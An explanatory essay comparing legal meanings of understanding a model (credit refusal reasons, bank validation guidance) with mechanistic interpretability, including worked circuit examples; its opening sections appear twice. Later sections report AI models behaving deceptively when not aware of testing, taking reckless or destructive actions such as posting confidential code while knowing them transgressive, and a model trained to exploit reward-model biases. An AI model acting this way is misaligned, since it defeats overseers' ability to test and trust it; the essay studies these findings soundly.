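# What the law means by understanding a model, compared with mechanistic interpretability

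## Two meanings of understanding a model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal components and computations that cause it. Legislators and regulators who require people to understand the models they rely on mean something different. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the main reasons. Under the official commentary on that duty, quoted in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018), the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored, but the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". So a lender can lawfully explain a refusal without knowing how its model computes, provided it knows which factors counted. Conversely, a researcher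 may trace the part of a network that does one small task and show by experiment that this part causes the behaviour, yet still not know whether the network is fit for use.

### Models, weights and training

A model here is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a loan application or a passage of text, and returns an output, such as a score or the next word. People can write such a function themselves. A traditional credit scorecard, for example, gives a set number of points for a steady job and for a clean repayment record, and a clerk can add them up. The first commercially viable AI programs, known as expert systems, were similar. Their designers represented knowledge in symbols, so a person could follow the whole chain of reasoning (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer 2023, *Bridging the Transparency Gap*).

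A neural network is a function made of very many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, and passes the result to the units after it. Engineers choose how to arrange the units, but training sets the weights. A program starts with random weights, runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of data. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the desired output is whatever came next in the text.

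Nobody writes the rules of a trained network by hand because nobody knows what rules to write. No linguist could list the instructions for continuing any English sentence sensibly, so training is used to find weights that work. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Developers have every weight of the finished network in a file, but a typical weight does not correspond to any rule that a person could read off.

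A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some statutes define the category by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

### Four kinds of understanding in law, and one in the laboratory

Legal rules about models and products call for four kinds of understanding. *Design rationale* is a written account of why the builders made a model the way they did: its purpose, data, method and assumptions. Bank supervisors look for it when judging whether a model's design is sound. *Reasons for a decision* are the main factors behind one outcome for one person. A refused borrower gets them in a phrase or two, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". *Known limitations* are the recorded conditions under which the makers expect a model to fail or advise against using it. For example, a lender that built its scorecard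 on salaried borrowers might record that it should not be used for the self-employed. *Validated performance* is evidence, from tests or real outcomes, that a model or product does what its maker claims for a stated use. Medicines regulators rely on it heavily, and can approve a drug based on clinical trials even if its mechanism is unknown.

Mechanistic interpretability offers circuit-level understanding. The researcher looks for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that stand for something recognisable, such as a name or a topic. She then looks for a circuit, a set of connected components that carries out one behaviour. She tests her proposal by intervening on the network, for instance by disabling the components and checking whether the behaviour disappears. The explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the network computes. If the tests go well,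 she has a causal claim about the network's insides, which none of the four legal kinds supplies, but it covers only one behaviour on the sort of inputs she tried. Barez and colleagues, who surveyed whether understanding how models work makes them safer, consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the failures that other methods miss.

I think it is wrong to treat the circuit as real understanding and the legal kinds as paperwork. An old credit-scoring system that Selbst and Barocas describe shows why.

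## Two meanings of understanding a model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal components and computations that cause it. Legislators and regulators also require people to understand the models they rely on, but they mean something different by "understand". In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the main reasons. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, quote the official commentary on that duty, under which the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored, but the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". So a lender can lawfully explain a refusal without knowing how its model computes, provided it knows which factors counted.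 Conversely, a researcher may trace the part of a network that does one small task and show by experiment that this part causes the behaviour, yet still be unable to say whether the network is fit for use.

### Models, weights and training

A model here is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a loan application or a passage of text, and returns an output, such as a score or the next word. People can write such a function by hand. A traditional credit scorecard gives a number of points for a steady job and a number for a clean repayment record, and a clerk can add them up. The first commercially viable AI programs, known as expert systems, were similar. Their designers represented knowledge in symbols, so that a person could follow the chain of reasoning, according to *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023).

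A neural network is a function made of a very large number of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, and passes the result to later units. Engineers choose how to arrange the units, but training sets the weights. The weights start out random. A program runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps over a very large amount of data. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the desired output is whatever came next in the text.

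Nobody writes the rules of a trained network by hand because nobody knows what rules to write. No linguist could list the instructions for continuing any English sentence sensibly, so developers use training to find weights that work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The developers can see every weight, but a typical weight does not correspond to any rule that a person could read off.

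A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some statutes define the category by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model.

### Four kinds of understanding in law, and one in the laboratory

Legal rules about models and products call for four kinds of understanding. *Design rationale* is a written account of why the builders made a model as they did, covering its purpose, data, method and assumptions. Bank supervisors look for it when they judge whether a model's design is sound. *Reasons for a decision* are the main factors behind one outcome for one person. A refused borrower gets them in a phrase or two, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". *Known limitations* are the recorded conditions under which the makers expect a model to fail or advise against using it. For example, a lender that built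 its scorecard on salaried borrowers might record that it should not be used for the self-employed. *Validated performance* is evidence, from tests or real outcomes, that a model or product does what its maker claims for a stated use. Medicines regulators rely on it heavily, and can approve a drug based on clinical trials even when its mechanism is unknown.

Mechanistic interpretability offers circuit-level understanding. The researcher looks for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that stand for something recognisable, such as a name or a topic. She then looks for a circuit, a set of connected components that carries out one behaviour. She tests her proposal by intervening on the network, for instance by disabling the components and checking whether the behaviour disappears. The explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the network computes. If the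 tests succeed, she has a causal claim about the network's internals, which none of the four legal kinds of understanding provides. That claim covers only one behaviour on the sort of inputs she tried. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are enough to deal with the failures that other methods miss.

An old credit-scoring system that Selbst and Barocas describe suggests that circuit-level understanding should not automatically rank above the legal kinds. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. Those with between six months and a year and five months got 30, and those with between a year and a half and three years and five months got 27. Nobody got 39 again until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Anyone can apply this rule, but hardly anyone can see why a lender would want it. Selbst and Barocas call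 such a model nonintuitive, and they call a model inscrutable when a person cannot follow its rules at all. A perfect circuit-level account would let people follow the rules, but it would not explain why a lender would want them. For that, they recommend records of how the developers built the model, including the options they considered and rejected, which is close to what a supervisor means by design rationale.

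### Four questions to put to every case

The legal regimes differ from one another as much as they differ from laboratory research, and four questions bring the differences out.

1. *Who must understand?* It may be the lender, the refused applicant, a supervisor, or the engineers who built the product. An explanation that satisfies one of them can be useless to another. A circuit diagram serves a specialist and almost nobody else.
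2. *What must they understand?* It may be a decision (this refusal), the model (the scoring function and how it treats everyone), the product (the lending service, with its staff, cut-offs and appeals) or the process (how the team chose its data, built the model and tested it).
3. *What counts as evidence?* Possible answers include a file of documents, a short list of reasons, trial results and an experiment on the network's components. Whatever the form, someone else should be able to check it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of circuits as regulatory evidence, makes the point that a circuit-level filing is worth something only if a second analyst, given the same system and tool, would file something compatible.
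4. *What follows if the understanding is missing?* The consequence may be damages, a fine, a supervisor's criticism, or a refusal to let the product on to the market. Only the last of these bars a release. A US lender that sends a vague refusal letter breaks the credit rules, but those rules did not make it get its model approved before it started lending.

### Explaining a decision and explaining a model

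Legal scholars have focused mostly on the second question, particularly the difference between explaining a decision and explaining a model. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) illustrate this difference with a loan in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*. An explanation of the decision would be that the bank refused this applicant because of a low income, while an explanation of the model would be that the bank lends to every applicant who earns more than €100,000. They then sort European law by which explanation it requires. Company directors who rely on a model's advice and people subject to automated decisions need an explanation of the decision. Manufacturers, who must sell safe products and may have to pay for defective ones, have more use for an explanation of the model.

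Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, had made a similar distinction between "subject-centric" and "model-centric" explanations. Their model-centric explanation has five parts: the model's type and the intentions behind it; descriptions of the training data; performance on unseen data; simplified accounts of how inputs become outputs; and how the developers tested and screened the model. Only the simplified accounts concern computation, and Edwards and Veale note that these must be incomplete, since otherwise they could replace the complex model. The other four parts overlap heavily with design rationale and validated performance. So a lawyer who asks for an explanation of the model is usually not asking for a circuit.

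The two kinds of explanation are connected. Edwards and Veale imagine a model with two input variables that accepts some applicants and rejects others. One rejected applicant only needs to increase one variable to be accepted. Another sits in an odd pocket of rejections and could be accepted by moving either variable up or down. That correctly explains why he was rejected, but it will probably leave him wondering why the model has such a pocket.

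In its 2011 ISION judgment, Germany's Federal Supreme Court held that directors who take outside advice must choose an independent and qualified expert, disclose all the relevant documents, and check the advice for plausibility. Scholars disagree about what the plausibility check requires when the adviser is a model. Langenbucher, a legal scholar, argues that directors never had to explain an expert's mental processes. They compared the opinion with market knowledge, experience and intuition, and she thinks they can do the same with a black box. Fresz and colleagues reply that the director has to examine the report itself for wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions that a layperson could recognise. A bare score would fail this test because it contains nothing to examine. Their reply seems persuasive, but even this stricter reading requires only reasons that a layperson can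 assess.

### Explainability is not legal transparency

Inconsistent vocabulary makes this distinction harder to follow than it needs to be. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses "explainability" for why a system gave an output and "interpretability" for how it works inside. Gyevnar and colleagues instead call a model interpretable when it is simple enough for a reasonably skilled person to understand unaided. The networks studied in mechanistic interpretability research are not that simple. Gyevnar and colleagues also distinguish explainability and interpretability from justification. A self-driving car might justify stopping for a pedestrian as lawful and safe without describing the mechanism that turned camera images into braking. Many legal duties to give reasons are closer to requiring a justification than an account of the mechanism.

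They mainly warn against "equating algorithmic explainability with legal transparency outright". Researchers in explainable AI tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm and a goal in itself, but in law it is a means to other ends, such as holding someone accountable. A trustworthy system gives its user good reasons to accept an output, whereas an accountable one lets people assign blame when the output is wrong, and the two may need different information. For AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by using other software, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that compliance will probably depend on reconstructing the inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes. Such a log can show who approved what without including any information about the model's circuits.

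Sometimes the injured person does not want an explanation. Edwards and Veale give the example of Mario Costeja González, who went to court because a Google search on his name led to an old newspaper page about a debt he had long since repaid. He wanted the link removed and apparently did not care why the algorithm ranked it so high.

There is also no general legal duty to make AI explainable. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) calls it a "persistent myth" that EU law requires every AI-based decision to be explainable. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes current regulation as focused on outcomes, without prescribing a method. Under such rules, a regulator could accept a circuit as evidence, but a developer could usually comply without one.

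### Whether missing mechanistic understanding should bar a release

The policy question is whether regulators should stop a developer from releasing a frontier model when nobody can give a mechanistic account of how it works.

The case for a bar starts from the weakness of testing. Barez and colleagues argue that standard safety measures, such as training on human feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under training or testing while pursuing some other aim. If a model behaves well because it is under test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the problem, but examining its internals might.

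However, nobody can currently meet this bar. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes full mechanistic understanding of long agentic behaviour as far beyond current capabilities, though it considers work on particular safety-critical mechanisms feasible in the near term. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says it is still largely an open question whether interpretability can support credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent, even for models with public weights. Fresz and colleagues had earlier reached a similar view about models in ordinary products, finding that explanation methods are more likely to reveal a defect than to prove there are none. A strict bar would therefore amount, for now, to a ban on new frontier models. Anyone who wants a ban can argue for it directly, but it is a much bigger step than a documentation requirement.

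Supporters of a bar often add that no other industry sells things it does not understand. This claim can be checked against existing law and practice. A precedent for the bar would be a rule that keeps a product off the market if there is no account of its internal workings, however good its test results and documentation. Rules that require reasons, a technical file or trial data are precedents only for making release depend on those things.

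The lack of a true precedent would not settle the policy question either. Legislators wrote many of the existing rules with credit scores and medicines in mind, which cannot distinguish a test from ordinary use. If the worry about deception is right, frontier models may be able to make that distinction.

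## A circuit-level explanation worked through

The main reason to look inside a frontier model is the worry that it might behave differently under test. The standard worked example of looking inside a model comes from a much smaller one, GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how it completes one kind of sentence.

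### The task and the circuit

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification. They generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates, filling in common first names, places and objects. A language model gives every candidate for the next word a score called a logit, and the researchers measured success by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

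A person could do the task in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

Wang and colleagues claim that the network does something very similar. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head copies information from earlier words to a later position in the text, and its "attention" is how heavily it draws on each earlier word. They found that 26 of the 144 heads are mainly responsible for the behavior, and sorted them into seven classes.

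| Class | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Previous Token | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction | 4 | Use that mark to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the Name Movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
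| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the Name Movers are disabled |

The Negative Name Movers make the model less likely to give the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the penalty in training when the model is confidently wrong.

### How patching and ablation test each part

Nothing in the network carries these labels. The researchers assigned them after two kinds of experiment, patching and ablation.

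Patching replaces a component's output in one run of a model with its output from another run. The researchers ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes every clue to the answer. They then reran the original sentence with one head's output taken from the run with unrelated names, and held the other heads fixed so that the change could travel only along the route under study. If the logit gap fell, the head mattered on that route. They began at the output and worked backwards. Three heads near the end of the network had large direct effects, and the researchers called these Name Movers. Four earlier heads controlled where the Name Movers attend, and further patching led back to the heads that detect the repetition.

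Each class of head then needed its own check. If Name Movers copy whatever name they attend to, a head attending entirely to "Mary" should move "Mary" up the list of candidates. The researchers computed this effect for many names. For Name Movers, the attended name ranked in the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-Inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. By patching in outputs from altered sentences, the researchers could reverse either signal. The logit gap was then roughly 2.31 × *P* + 0.99 × *N*, where *P* (position) and *N* (name) are 1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one. With both signals reversed, the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The formula's average error was 7% of the normal gap, and a vague explanation about grammar could not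 have predicted the results this precisely.

Ablation disables a component. Later parts of the network may depend on the component's usual level of output, so Wang and colleagues replaced the output with its average over the scrambled sentences instead of setting it to zero. When they disabled all three Name Movers this way, the logit gap shrank by only 5%, because the Backup Name Movers took over. An ablation with little effect therefore does not prove that a component is idle. The researchers suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random, but they did not establish this.

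### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then scored the whole circuit on three criteria. *Faithfulness* is how well the circuit does the task alone. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, the logit gap was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the performance.

*Completeness* asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. If it does, disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the full model should hurt both about equally. There are far too many combinations of heads to try them all. Random combinations and whole classes gave small discrepancies, but a search designed to find the worst combination produced a discrepancy of 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. (That this percentage matches the faithfulness score is a coincidence, and here a high figure is bad.)

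*Minimality* is the test of whether every head in the circuit is needed. Each one passed, meaning that removing it changed the result by at least 1% of the original gap in at least one setting. For some heads, the change was not much larger.

Faithfulness is the score people quote most readily, but it is a poor guide on its own. A naive circuit with about half as many heads fell short of the full model by only 0.1, yet random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete. A regulator who asked only for a faithfulness score could have accepted the worse explanation.

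The circuit did have a practical use in predicting an error. Since the model relies on spotting a repeated name, repeating the other name should confuse it. Wang and colleagues added a short sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John hands something over. On these passages the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. In legal terms this is a known limitation, found by studying the mechanism, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit.

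They also list what they did not explain. The circuit does not cover the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which are blocks of ordinary units between the attention layers, although the model cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled. The researchers also do not know why the S-Inhibition heads attend where they do.

### From attention heads to features

The same approach is hard to apply to larger models because one head or unit usually has many unrelated functions. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many of them.

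A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating the concepts again. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a much larger set of units, with a penalty for using many at once. Because it must rebuild each input from a few units, a unit often comes to stand for something recognisable. Researchers call these units features and label them by reading the passages that activate them most. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the method assumes, among other things, that features are sparse and that the network represents them linearly. If those assumptions are wrong, the tool may fail to find the concepts.

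*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces a model's computations using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that learns to reproduce the output of the MLP blocks using sparse features. Substituting the transcoder for those blocks gives a "replacement model" that is easier to study. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. On a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts.

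To study a single prompt, the researchers add the missing activity back in as "error nodes" so that the totals match the original model exactly. They can measure these nodes but not interpret them. They also copy the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are features, input tokens, errors and possible outputs, and whose links show how much each node directly affects another. Even short prompts can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph accounts for.

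### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to an unfinished sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

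A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model output other state capitals. They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would not produce the capital of California.

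The example is a success, and Lindsey and colleagues say they chose their examples for that reason. They estimate that the graphs give "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried" and that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues describe some of the failures. The model refused a scrambled request to write malware, but nobody could trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model chose 1945, but the graph showed only that it picked option B because B was marked as correct. The model used attention to identify the correct option, and the method does not explain attention. The 2025 graphs have this gap, but Wang's older method did not, because Wang and colleagues studied attention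 heads.

*What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the error may even be irreducible and argues that unexplained nodes undermine the purpose of looking for interpretable circuits. This objection seems too strong for the Dallas case, where the intervention worked despite the error nodes, but it is fair for the malware request.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

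Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a valid explanation in this field as one that is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

*Model-level* means that the explanation concerns only the neural network, not the surrounding system, which includes the rule for choosing a word from the network's scores, any tools it can use and any other models working with it. *Ontic* means that the explanation refers to things actually present in the network, not to rules of thumb that help people predict its behaviour but correspond to nothing inside it.

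A *causal-mechanistic* explanation traces a continuous chain from cause to result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with statistical explanations (ice cream sales rise with the temperature), explanations by purpose (the heart is for pumping blood) and explanations by general law. According to their companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a *falsifiable* explanation yields testable predictions. An explanation that would fit any experimental result is not falsifiable.

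By this standard, most of what the law asks for is not a mechanistic explanation. A design rationale explains largely by purpose, and validated performance is statistical evidence. A lender's reasons for refusing credit may depend on cut-offs and staff decisions outside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition only marks out a field and does not dismiss other kinds of explanation as useless, but a statute that borrowed it would exclude nearly everything that supervisors currently read.

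The definition is also hard for circuits to meet. Wang's circuit leaves out the MLPs, so its causal chain has gaps. Its 87% score measures what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs. They want explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. The patching experiments, unlike the 87% score, give some evidence of that.

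The difference also matters for attribution graphs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a short project posted on LessWrong, used a toy model whose true computation was already known. The transcoder could rewrite a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps, which gave the right outputs but misrepresented how the model computed them. The penalty for using many features encouraged this rewriting. The project offers only preliminary evidence of the same problem in real language models.

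The precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They think a coarse explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while guarantees about a safety-critical system may need a much finer one. A regulator that required "an explanation" without stating how precise it must be would leave that choice to the developer.

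### What a developer used these methods for in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability in the assessments that accompany its releases, which developers publish in documents called system cards. In its February card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported experimenting with attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's internal activity) as practical tools for investigating behaviour.

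*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes another tool from the same pre-release audit. One network turns a pattern of activity into an English description, and a second tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training the two together pushes the description to carry real information. The tool revealed cases in which Claude's internal activity represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention it. Training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked the findings with independent methods. Such a description can reveal an internal state, but it is not a circuit because it does not trace a chain of causes.

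The card for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. According to *Section 4a* of hugobowne's summary of the card, features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during episodes of misbehaviour, including posting confidential code publicly. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and was not pursuing hidden goals. *Section 4b* describes an automated pipeline that monitored samples of training transcripts using features for deception, reward hacking (gaming the training signal) and awareness of evaluation.

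Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, also from April, is directly relevant to the worry about tests. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, its deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier generation. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning and released the model anyway. Interpretability provided evidence that ordinary testing would have missed, and this evidence informed the release decision but did not determine it.

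In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of users' goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with Anthropic's low misalignment risk rating for the later Mythos 5.2, but described the marginal risk judgements as "a function of vibes". These examples all come from one company examining its own models, so they cannot show what other developers do.

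In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had also shifted its priorities substantially, from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks to work likely to help with safety within 18 months. That work includes monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of incidents. One reason for the shift is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the written reasoning is a weaker safeguard.

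### Explaining a behaviour, detecting a feature, listing everything

People often conflate three claims that need very different evidence when they go from "researchers can see inside the model" to "researchers know what the model can do".

The name circuit and the Dallas trace support, within limits, the claim that researchers can explain a particular behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as proof that specific mechanisms operate in certain contexts, but say they cannot guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere.

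Researchers can also detect when a named feature, such as one for deception, is active. Most of the 2026 system card work involved this, and it requires much less than tracing a circuit. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to get high ratings from the automated scorers used in training by exploiting their known biases. A feature representing those biases was active in all 100 test prompts laid out as conversations with an assistant, but in only 1 of 100 when the same text appeared without that layout. Suppressing the bias-related features cut the rate at which the model added an unrequested verse to its poems from about 48% to 12%.

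Detecting the feature did not fully explain the model's behavior. One of the biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate for soup. The bias features contributed only weakly to this recommendation, which came mostly from other pathways that training had apparently built in. A monitor that correctly detected the active bias features would still have been wrong to treat them as the main cause. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing that there was a hidden goal to find, which an inspector of an ordinary model would not have.

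Nobody has come close to justifying the most ambitious claim, that researchers can list everything a network can do. Ameisen and colleagues say that their dictionaries are too small to hold a feature for every concept the model may represent. The graphs also show only active features by default, yet a model may give an answer precisely because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features. Features can also be oddly narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve.

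Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied the internal representations that a model could put into words. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that they found these by measuring the average effect of each piece of internal activity on later outputs across many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues compare this workspace to conscious access in the brain, where most processing stays out of reach. Even a complete map of the workspace would therefore fall short of a full list, since it would leave out most of what the network does.

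The other result came in October from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's estimate, from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole is one direction, positive or negative, in which a unit can be active. If this holds up, it weakens the case for superposition and makes the parts of a network much easier to label. Mowshowitz considers the work solid but in some ways overstated, and notes that the 90% is not comparable with the 1.7% of earlier work. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* welcomes the result while calling interpretability "very far from being solved". Even perfect labels would describe only the parts, not what they can do together on inputs that nobody has tried. Learning that would require further work of the kind that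 Wang and colleagues needed a whole paper to do for one sentence pattern.

This gap is the central problem for a release condition. A regulator who wants assurance that a model has no dangerous capability needs a nearly complete list of its features, since a feature that no one has found may still be there. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* left open whether the field can support claims that a capability is absent, and the 2026 work on production models does not settle the question.

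### The four questions, asked of a circuit

*Who must understand?* For now, only the specialists who made the circuit and others with similar training understand it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing attribution graphs of popular models with public weights, so outsiders can check a circuit in those models. To check one in a model with private weights, they need the developer to give them access.

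*What must they understand?* The name circuit explains how a model behaves over a family of inputs. An attribution graph explains a single output for a single prompt, so it is closer to the explanation of a decision than it looks. Neither covers the whole product, with its tools, filters and users. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this limit of model-level explanation and expect it to matter more for systems of several interacting agents. A circuit also doesn't show why the developers built the model as they did.

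*What counts as evidence?* The evidence is experimental. Researchers patch or disable the proposed parts and check whether the model changes as predicted. This is better evidence of causation than a file of documents can offer, but the result depends on choices such as the ablation method, the pruning threshold and the sentences tested. The discussion of EU technical documentation below covers how much circuits change with those choices.

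In the cases above, missing understanding had no automatic consequence. Anthropic chose to use these methods, decided how much weight to give them, and released models whose mechanisms it could explain only in small part. Some people have proposed making interpretability a legal requirement, but bank supervisors have had to decide for years what to do about models that a bank cannot fully explain.

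## Bank model guidance: conceptual soundness and its 2026 revision

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, how much money to hold against losses and which payments look fraudulent. A US bank needs no advance approval for most of them, but examiners from three federal agencies look at how it builds and checks them: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk, the harm a bank may suffer from decisions based on a model's output. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, and on 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

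### Conceptual soundness in 2011

SR 11-7 divided validation, the checking of a model by people who did not build it, into an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and an analysis of outcomes. Conceptual soundness meant the quality of the model's design and construction. Validators read the developers' documentation, reviewed the evidence for the chosen methods and variables, and checked whether those choices fitted published research and sound industry practice. They might also change an input slightly to see whether the output changed sensibly.

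For a model that predicts default from income, debts and payment history, the validator would ask why the developers chose those inputs, whether there is an economic reason to expect heavy debt to lead to default, and whether the data included a recession. These questions are about the developers' judgement, so the answers mostly explain why they designed the model as they did.

For a traditional model, the validator could read the computation too. A logistic regression, long a standard tool for credit scoring, gives each input one weight, so she could check that the weight on debt had the right sign. A neural network has no single weight per input that she could check this way. The 2011 guidance also called for documentation detailed enough that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. Explaining how the model operates was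 the closest SR 11-7 came to calling for a mechanism, and the guidance did not specify how detailed that explanation had to be.

### Why banks treated guidance as a rule

Guidance does not have the force of law, but examiners can criticise what they find in a bank's files. A bank that departed from SR 11-7 had to persuade an examiner that its own approach was just as good, and many banks found it easier to follow the text.

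Annual validation is the clearest example of guidance being read as a requirement. SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, which is less work than validating it again. In 2025 the OCC told small banks that its guidance "does not, and should not be interpreted to, require" annual validation. It also promised not to give a bank negative feedback solely for how often or how widely it validates, as the ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025) reported. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes the clarification as correcting earlier misinterpretations. The agencies have since said that banks often read their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers as prescriptive too, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*.

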